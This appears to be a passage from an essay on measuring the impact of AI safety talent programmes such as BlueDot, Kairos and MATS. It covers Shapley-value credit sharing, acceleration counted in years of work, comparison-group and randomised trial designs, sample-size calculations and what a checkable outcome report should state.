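If four organisations are all necessary for an outcome, the Shapley value gives each a quarter of the credit, so each one's cost per outcome looks four times as high as it would under the counterfactual. A course that switched to Shapley values while its competitors kept reporting counterfactuals would therefore look less cost-effective, even if nothing about the course had changed.

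### What a funder needs to know

One objection to sharing credit is that it doesn't show a funder where the next grant would add the most. In the donors' example, suppose one donor has already paid $1,000 into the joint project. The other can complete it and add 15 units, or fund a separate project and add 10. A donor who compared a 7.5-unit share of the joint project with 10 units would choose the separate project, and the world would be 5 units worse off. A defender of Shapley values can reasonably reply that a payment already made is part of the background, and that only people who still have a decision to make should share the credit. But when only one decision is left, the Shapley value is the same as the counterfactual value.

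The right figure for a funder therefore depends on which programmes the decision affects. Suppose 100 people take both the course and the fellowship. The course costs £10,000 per person (far more than an online course would), the fellowship costs £12,500 per person, and the funder will pay up to £50,000 for each additional career.

| | Total cost | Careers by counterfactual | Cost per career | Careers by Shapley value | Cost per career |
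|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | £1,000,000 | 25 | £40,000 | 15 | £66,700 |
| Fellowship | £1,250,000 | 30 | £41,700 | 20 | £62,500 |
| Both together | £2,250,000 | 35 | £64,300 | 35 | £64,300 |

If somebody else will pay for the course regardless, the funder should support the fellowship, because £41,700 is below the limit. Using the Shapley figure of £62,500 would wrongly rule it out. But if the funder pays for both programmes, each will look worth keeping when judged by the careers that would be lost if it alone closed, even though the pair costs £64,300 per career and isn't worth the money. A funder who supports several connected programmes should therefore also estimate what would happen if it closed them together.

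Filling a job may also add little to the field. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one vacancy worth 100 units of good and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the Shapley value gives the organisation 75 units and each applicant about 8. With seven, the organisation should get 87.5 (Sempere gives 85.7, which is the figure for six). Removing any one applicant would lose nothing, because another would fill the post. A course whose graduates mostly beat equally good candidates to scarce jobs may change those graduates' careers while adding little to the work done.

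All these calculations need a probability for each combination of programmes, and nobody has observed those probabilities. Hannah's four programmes have 16 possible combinations, from none to all four, and ten programmes have 1,024. Few or no real people have taken most of these combinations, since hardly anyone reaches a competitive fellowship without some earlier step. A calculation for two programmes needs only four probabilities, and careful guesses at those are more useful than poor guesses at all 1,024. An organiser who publishes Shapley values should also publish the assumed probabilities.

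### Programmes that open a door

Early programmes are easy to under-credit because people forget them. This is probably a bigger problem for a single dinner than for years in a local group, since local groups did best in Open Phil's survey when nobody prompted respondents to think of them.

It is also easy to overlook a programme whose only effect was to lead someone to another one. Suppose Hannah could only have heard of the course at the student group's dinner, and not from a friend. Without the dinner, she wouldn't have taken the course, and her chance of a career would have been 15% instead of 40%. Removing the dinner now lowers her chance by 25 points, the same as removing the course, although the dinner taught her almost nothing.

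The three programmes can come in six orders. The group adds 5 points in one of them, 25 in two and nothing in the other three, an average of 9.2. The course also gets 9.2 and the fellowship 16.7. Here is how the credit changes:

| | Friend would have told her | Only the group would have told her |
|---|---|---|
| Student group | 0 | 9.2 |
| Course | 15 | 9.2 |
| Fellowship | 20 | 16.7 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

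The fellowship's share has fallen even though the fellowship hasn't changed. If the student group had run the course itself, the two would count as one programme and get 15 points, compared with a combined 18.3 when counted separately. Sempere found the same problem in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies. Organisers therefore have to agree on what counts as a separate programme before calculating credit, and each will be able to see which definition gives its own programme more.

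Early programmes are just as easy to over-credit, because people who are already interested look for courses. Jamie Bernardi, who helped found BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that its organisers could never know which later steps people had taken because of the course, and that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. He is right about any one person, but the average effect on a whole intake is easier to estimate if there is a suitable comparison group.

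Kairos believes it was the main route into AI safety for a very large fraction of its 80 or so participants in full-time roles. It points out that it works near the start of the funnel, that many of these people had taken part in no other organisation's programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after its own. It also accepts that it's hard to be sure what they would have done otherwise. If someone took part only in Kairos's programmes, that is good evidence that Kairos doesn't have to share credit with other programmes, but much weaker evidence that the person wouldn't have entered the field without Kairos. In Hannah's example, 10% of people who take only the course reach the field, and half of those would have done so with no programme at all.

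### BlueDot's 20 and 85

Of the 105 people from BlueDot's 2022 course who moved into AI safety work, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, because they planned to do something else or hadn't done any career planning. BlueDot judged from their application forms and survey answers that most of the 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course, but wrote in its conclusion that all 20 would be working on something else. "Most" could mean as few as 11, so the course's cost of about £150,000 comes to between £7,500 and £13,700 for each of these careers, compared with about £1,400 if all 105 are counted.

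A person with no career plans may still be quite likely to enter the field. All 20 had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, and over the next two years ChatGPT made AI a subject of daily news. Some would probably have moved towards AI safety without the course, and others may have done so mainly because of a fellowship they took afterwards.

BlueDot could test how informative the application answers are by reporting how many of the other participants had expressed no interest. Suppose 60 of the 324 people who weren't yet working on AI safety had expressed none. Then 33% of them (20 ÷ 60) entered the field, about the same as the 32% (85 ÷ 264) of those who had wanted to. Stated interest would not have predicted who entered the field, and a lack of it would be poor evidence that the course changed someone's mind. If 200 had expressed no interest, the rates would be 10% and 69%, and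 the answers would be much more informative.

The remaining 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot says the course accelerated their impact by helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. This may give the course too little credit for some of them, since tentative plans often come to nothing and a few of the 85 might have given up without the course, and too much for others, who would have found the same job just as soon. BlueDot relied on their survey answers, but alumni can only guess when they would have found a role without the course.

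### Counting acceleration in years of work

An organiser can use years of work in the field to count both people who entered earlier because of the course and people who would never have entered without it. For each year, the organiser subtracts the number who would have been working in the field without the course from the number who are, then adds up the differences. The table shows this calculation for an invented intake of 100.

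| People working in the field in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Years of work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the course | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| Without it, if the course only speeds people up | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Without it, if ten people would never have entered | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The two scenarios without the course are identical for the first three years. After that, the gain from acceleration stays at 30 years of work, while the gain from new careers keeps growing by ten years of work each year. BlueDot counted its alumni after about two years, when even a perfect comparison group might not have shown whether the course had created new careers or accelerated existing plans.

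Applying this to BlueDot's 105 requires several assumptions, and those below are guesses except for the course's cost and the counts of 20 and 85.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 20, people who would never have entered | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Years each of them works in the field | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Of the 85, people who started sooner | half | all | all |
| Average time they gained | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
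| Total years of work gained | 44 | 118 | 185 |
| Cost per year of work | £3,400 | £1,300 | £800 |

In the middle column, the 20 account for 75 years of work and the 85 for about 43. The total depends heavily on where BlueDot drew the line between the two groups. If ten of the 85 would never have entered the field without the course, each of them counts for five years instead of six months, which adds 45 years to the total, more than the acceleration of all 85.

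The table also assumes that someone who starts six months sooner still leaves on the same date. If she would spend six years in the field whenever she began, starting early makes those years come sooner but adds no extra work. That may still be valuable, especially to someone who thinks the next few years will matter most. An organiser who believes earlier years are worth more can give them a higher weight and state that weight. When several programmes helped, their organisers can divide the years among them in the same way as percentage points.

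### Checking attribution against experiments

Advertisers also have to work out who would have acted anyway, and some have been able to check their estimates against experiments. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 campaigns for which Facebook had randomly chosen some users never to see the adverts. The difference between the two random groups shows the true effect, apart from chance variation. They then ignored the control group and estimated the effect as most advertisers have to, by comparing people who saw an advert with similar people who did not.

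Those estimates were usually too high, though some were much too low, and in half of the campaigns they were wrong by a factor of three. One reason is that Facebook aims adverts at people who are likely to buy. Another is that people who spend more time online see more adverts and buy more. Similarly, keen students go to more events and apply for more jobs.

Better data didn't solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test on 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They tried matching, which pairs people who had a similar chance of seeing the advert, and a newer method based on machine learning. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the adverts increased each action.

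| Action | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For early actions, the machine-learning median was about three times the experimental one, and for late actions it was nearly five times. People who run introductory courses don't have 5,000 pieces of information about each applicant, and the outcome they most want to claim is a late one. Suppose 20% of a course's participants enter the field, compared with 5% of similar people who didn't take it, which is a lift of 300%. If the comparison exaggerates the lift threefold, the true lift is 100%, and 10% of the participants would have entered the field anyway. The course would then have added 10 percentage points rather than the 15 suggested by the comparison.

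The error may not be the same size for courses. An algorithm chooses who sees an advert, while people choose whether to apply for a course. Weeks of reading and discussion should also have a larger effect than an advert, so the same bias would distort the result less. Job training is a closer comparison. According to Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, the economist Robert LaLonde tested statistical methods against a randomised trial of a training programme in 1986 and found that many failed to reproduce its results. Newer methods have since reproduced them using the same data.

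The later advertising study also found the methods worked better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the company before. Gordon and colleagues suggest that few new customers would have bought anyway, so more of their purchases were due to the adverts. If the same is true of careers, comparing students who did and didn't come to an opening dinner should be less misleading than comparing people who did and didn't get a fellowship, most of whom were already trying to enter the field.

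## Testing whether the course made a difference

To measure what a course changed, an organiser has to compare what happens to people who took it with what happens to similar people who didn't. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such comparisons at 17 programmes that bring people into the field, including BlueDot, Kairos and MATS, and found none.

| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
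|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one against the live page, so her counts leave out private evaluations and anything the search missed. Most of the 17 are selective fellowships rather than introductory courses, and Kairos appears three times, under its own name and through SPAR and Pathfinder.

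She considered MATS one of the most transparent programmes. It reports a 46% response rate for its alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have reached the field anyway, in which case the survey results partly reflect whom MATS selects. They might still have needed a mentor, though, and a survey of alumni can't show whether they would have reached the field without MATS.

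### The replies

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. Thomas-Walters asked for them to be published so that programmes could learn from one another. These investigations may well have improved the funder's decisions, but nobody else can check them. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better, though he thought few people knew enough about AI safety to do it.

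He also objected that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, not to find people who would never have entered it. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes a comparison easier, because the date of a first job is observable. If accepted applicants start work after eight months on average and similar rejected applicants start after 14, the programme may have brought their start forward by six months.

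Kidd's third objection was that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects transformative AI soon enough that weakening even one intake through random selection could do harm. Thomas-Walters replied that organisers could study past rounds instead, without selecting anyone at random or making mentors accept fellows they didn't want. This is a good answer for any programme that has kept its old application scores, although the results would describe an older version of the programme.

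Other commenters thought that a few participants might account for most of the value. One who had worked with ML4Good said that its bootcamps are run mostly for the best three people out of 15, whom a study of borderline applicants would miss. Thomas-Walters countered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Even if so, a small effect on them could still matter most. Suppose a programme raises a borderline applicant's chance of a career in the field by 30 percentage points and an exceptional applicant's by 5. If the exceptional applicant would do 50 times as much good, the expected gain from helping them is about eight times as large. Thomas-Walters accepts that her method is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a programme should exist.

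### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Her main proposal is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70. Of the 40 applicants who scored 70 to 72, 16 (40%) work in the field 18 months later, compared with 10 of the 40 (25%) who scored 67 to 69. If the two groups were nearly alike when they applied, most of the 15-point gap is due to the fellowship or to chance. With more data, an analyst can estimate how outcomes rise with score on each side of the cut-off, then measure the jump at the cut-off.

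Selective fellowships reject many good applicants and usually score them, so they have plenty of people to compare, but the cut-off isn't always a single score. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, about 600 top scorers in MATS's largest selection track reached the final stage in 2026, where mentors ranked the people who had applied to them. The nearest equivalent to using a single cut-off score would be to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list. With around 100 mentors, that gives at most about 100 pairs per round, so MATS would need to combine several rounds. Thomas-Walters recommends combining programmes.

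Introductory courses often have too few narrowly rejected applicants to compare with participants. BlueDot Impact offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022, leaving 108 without one, and AIS Collab Germany rejected one of 83 applicants in summer 2024. If a course rejects only people who misunderstood its subject, they are too different from its participants to serve as a comparison group.

BlueDot now rejects more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course, so the method might work there if BlueDot scores them finely enough to identify near misses. Simply comparing accepted and rejected applicants would be misleading. Jones reports that BlueDot had rated 25% of participants in its March 2024 alignment course "neutral" at application, and that these people made up 20% of the strongest participants. They were therefore about three-quarters as likely as the others to be among the strongest.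 If careers followed the same pattern, 10% of accepted applicants and 7.5% of rejected ones could end up working in the field even if the course had no effect.

### A conference study with a comparison group

An open course could instead compare its participants with people who never applied. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) tried something similar for EAGxAustralia 2023, one of the regional effective altruism conferences that CEA supports. They surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people, mostly from a mailing list, who didn't attend. Their measure of the effect was:

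effect = change among attendees − change among non-attendees

This is called difference-in-differences. The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison works only if they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. The attendees had been to an average of 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had more than twice as many friends in the movement. Very keen people may naturally drift away a little while less involved people become keener. If so, the conference could have kept attendees as involved as before without any benefit appearing in the results.

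Of 20 numerical measures, only the change in donations differed significantly between attendees and non-attendees. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees A$1,263 less, a difference of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that the conference caused this. Many Australians donate in June, at the end of the tax year, and the first survey covered June but the second did not. Without the donors most likely to have caused the problem, the difference falls to A$341 and is no longer statistically significant.

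The study was also small, with 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answering both surveys. A commenter on Fodor and Tidmarsh's study reported a calculation that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its answer scales, equivalent to one person in five moving up a level, such as from taking an action monthly to weekly. An 80% chance would require about 200 people in each group. The study is therefore decent evidence against very large average effects, but not against modest ones. CEA's events team added that it mainly hopes for concrete changes to attendees' plans and thinks much of the value comes from a few people, whom such a small survey could easily miss.

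The evaluation cost roughly A$10,000, including about 100 hours of work. For larger conferences, Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest randomly admitting half of about 60 borderline applicants. This would make the admitted and rejected groups much more alike, but groups of 30 would still be far too small to detect modest effects.

### Random designs for open courses

Random selection gives the organiser two groups that differ only by chance at the start. The simplest version is a lottery when places run short. Suppose 150 people apply for 80 places. The organiser turns down 20 who have misunderstood the course, offers places to 80 of the other 130 at random, and checks what all 130 are doing two years later. The group offered places must include people who never came. Otherwise the organiser would be comparing keen people with everyone else again.

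A lottery is possible only when good applicants outnumber places. That happens even at some student groups. Georgia Tech's technical course, for example, had 150 applicants in autumn 2025 and accepted about 58. Applicants who lose the lottery may take a similar course elsewhere, so the lottery measures what this course adds beyond the alternatives. They should have to wait until the study ends before reapplying, which is hard to justify if the course has room. Random refusals can feel unfair, but it helps to tell applicants about the lottery beforehand, and they lose much less by missing a free course with public readings than by missing a paid fellowship.

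Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work helping animals, has already run a randomised trial of a similar course, which taught animal advocacy and career planning online over nine weeks. The charity randomly chose 161 of the 321 applicants to invite. Six months after applying, the share of people who reported making small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. The charity called the results tentative evidence of a benefit, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods.

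More people in the control group did not answer the later survey, which may have undone some of the benefit of randomising. If only the keenest rejected applicants replied, the control group would look too good and hide an effect of the course, but it would look too bad if those who had found something better to do ignored the survey. The charity also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids this problem but was probably too early to show most career changes. Later, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) estimated that the course had produced the equivalent of five extra top candidates taking average jobs. For people who took the course from 2022 onwards, the charity based such estimates on interviews, so it again relied on participants' own accounts.

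Where everybody gets a place, the organiser can randomly delay some people. For example, 100 of 200 accepted applicants could start in October and the other 100 in April, and the organiser would compare the two groups just before the April course begins. A provider with frequent rounds could do this easily. But the comparison lasts only six months, by which time few people will have changed jobs, and people who don't want to wait may take another course. This method is useful for measuring knowledge or applications to research programmes, but much less useful for measuring career changes.

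Another option is to randomise invitations to apply. Suppose a university lets organisers email 5,000 of its 10,000 students, chosen at random, while leaving the course open to all. Of those emailed, 8% take the course and 30 people (0.6%) later enter the field. Of the rest, 3% take it and 20 (0.4%) enter the field. For students who took the course only because of the email, the estimated effect is:

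(0.6% − 0.4%) ÷ (8% − 3%) = 4 percentage points

Nobody has to be turned away, and the result is directly relevant to an organiser considering more outreach. However, the estimate depends on the email having no other effect, such as leading students to a different programme. It is also very imprecise, because most of the 10,000 students never take the course. Even if the invitations did nothing, a gap of ten or more careers between the two halves would arise about 20% of the time. The organiser would also have to look up all 10,000 students.

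Finally, an organiser can give everyone the course and randomly vary one part of it, such as whether people get a one-hour careers call after the last meeting. Animal Advocacy Careers tested calls like this separately. The share of people who reported getting a new job or other role that could help animals was roughly ten percentage points higher in the group it invited to a call than in the group it didn't, but only 134 people had applied. Varying one part is easy and helps an organiser decide what to keep, but it can't show whether the rest of the course works. The result can also be misleading if participants share what they learned on the call with people who didn't get one.

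All four designs can overstate how much a course grows the field. If a participant gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in the control group, the gap between the two groups widens but the field doesn't grow. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they hired.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people enter full-time work without the course and 10% with it. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number needed in each arm, with p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, is approximately:

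n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The table gives the same calculation for other changes. Jones reported the project and attendance rates for BlueDot's two 2024 alignment rounds, and the other rates are invented.

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work within two years | 5% to 10% | 430 |
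| Full-time work within two years | 5% to 7.5% | 1,470 |
| Full-time work within six months | 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Starting a research programme | 15% to 25% | 250 |
| Submitting a project | 36% to 50% | 190 |
| Attending the last learning session | 67% to 71% | 2,100 |

A lottery also needs extra people because some winners won't use their place. In the animal advocacy trial, 120 of the 161 people invited (75%) completed at least a tenth of the course. If 75% of those offered a place start, and only starters benefit, the rate among everyone offered a place is 8.75% instead of 10%, and each arm needs about 710 people.

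A large online course can reach these numbers. BlueDot's August 2024 governance course received over 1,100 applications, enough for two arms of 430 if most of the applicants were suitable. The invented student group gets 60 applications a year, so it would need more than 14 years to recruit that many people. A trial using one year's applicants, with 30 people in each arm, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the course raised the rate from 5% to about 31%, which is hardly plausible for eight weeks of discussion. Finding no significant difference in such a trial would therefore be very weak evidence that the course had no effect.

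A larger trial can be informative even if its result isn't statistically significant. Suppose 6% of 430 people offered the course enter the field, compared with 5% of a control group of the same size. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 percentage points, so the offer probably didn't raise the share entering the field by as much as five points.

### Nearer outcomes and shared trials

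Measuring an earlier outcome, such as starting a research programme, reduces the number of people needed only if the course has a large effect on that outcome. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm, but detecting an increase from 45% to 50% takes about 1,560, because results vary more by chance when the outcome is common. Earlier outcomes are still attractive because a course might raise the share who start a research programme by ten percentage points, and the results arrive within a year.

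They can also be easier to change without affecting careers. With better templates, more participants may submit a project, while the number who later work in the field stays the same. Starting a research programme is a better main outcome because it requires more of participants, although it misses people who go straight into a job. The organiser should still look everyone up after two years, since extending a trial that has already randomised people takes little extra work. Checking 860 profiles at ten minutes each would take about 143 hours.

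Student groups could also run a trial together. If 43 groups each randomised 20 people, the trial would include 860, and Kairos supports more than 100 groups. Each group should randomise its own applicants, so that students at a famous university aren't compared with students elsewhere. Since many groups accept everyone, varying one element of the course would usually be more practical than refusing places.

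For some elements, such as training for organisers, the trial would have to randomise whole groups. It would then need more people than a trial that randomises individuals, because members of the same group tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With 20 people per group and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs nearly twice as many people.

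Pooling results across courses gives an average, which could hide a poor course among good ones. The groups also have to agree on the outcome, follow-up date and main analysis before anyone sees the results, and publish that plan. The person checking profiles shouldn't know who took the course, which may mean hiding the entry for it on participants' profiles. Application forms should explain that the organiser may follow applicants' careers for research, even if it rejects them, and ask for permission.

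### What a checkable report states

Most groups will never run a trial, but they can publish enough for readers to check their figures and see what kind of comparison, if any, supports them. The invented student group, with 32 starters and two people in full-time work, might report the following.

| Item | What the group reports |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Full-time work means at least half a working week in a job that meets the group's published criteria. Completion means attending six of eight meetings. |
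| Denominators | 60 applicants, 40 offers, 32 starters and 20 completers. No starter was already working in the field. |
| Dates | The course began on 2 October 2023. The group checked everyone's status as of 2 October 2025. |
| Response rates | 14 of 32 starters answered the survey: 12 of the 20 completers and 2 of the 12 others. |
| Results and unknowns | 2 in full-time work, 24 known to be doing something else and 6 unknown. The rate among starters is between 6% and 25%. |
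| Costs | £1,200 for food, rooms and printing, plus 150 unpaid hours of organisers' time. |
| Comparison used | None. The rate describes what participants did and doesn't estimate the effect of the course. |
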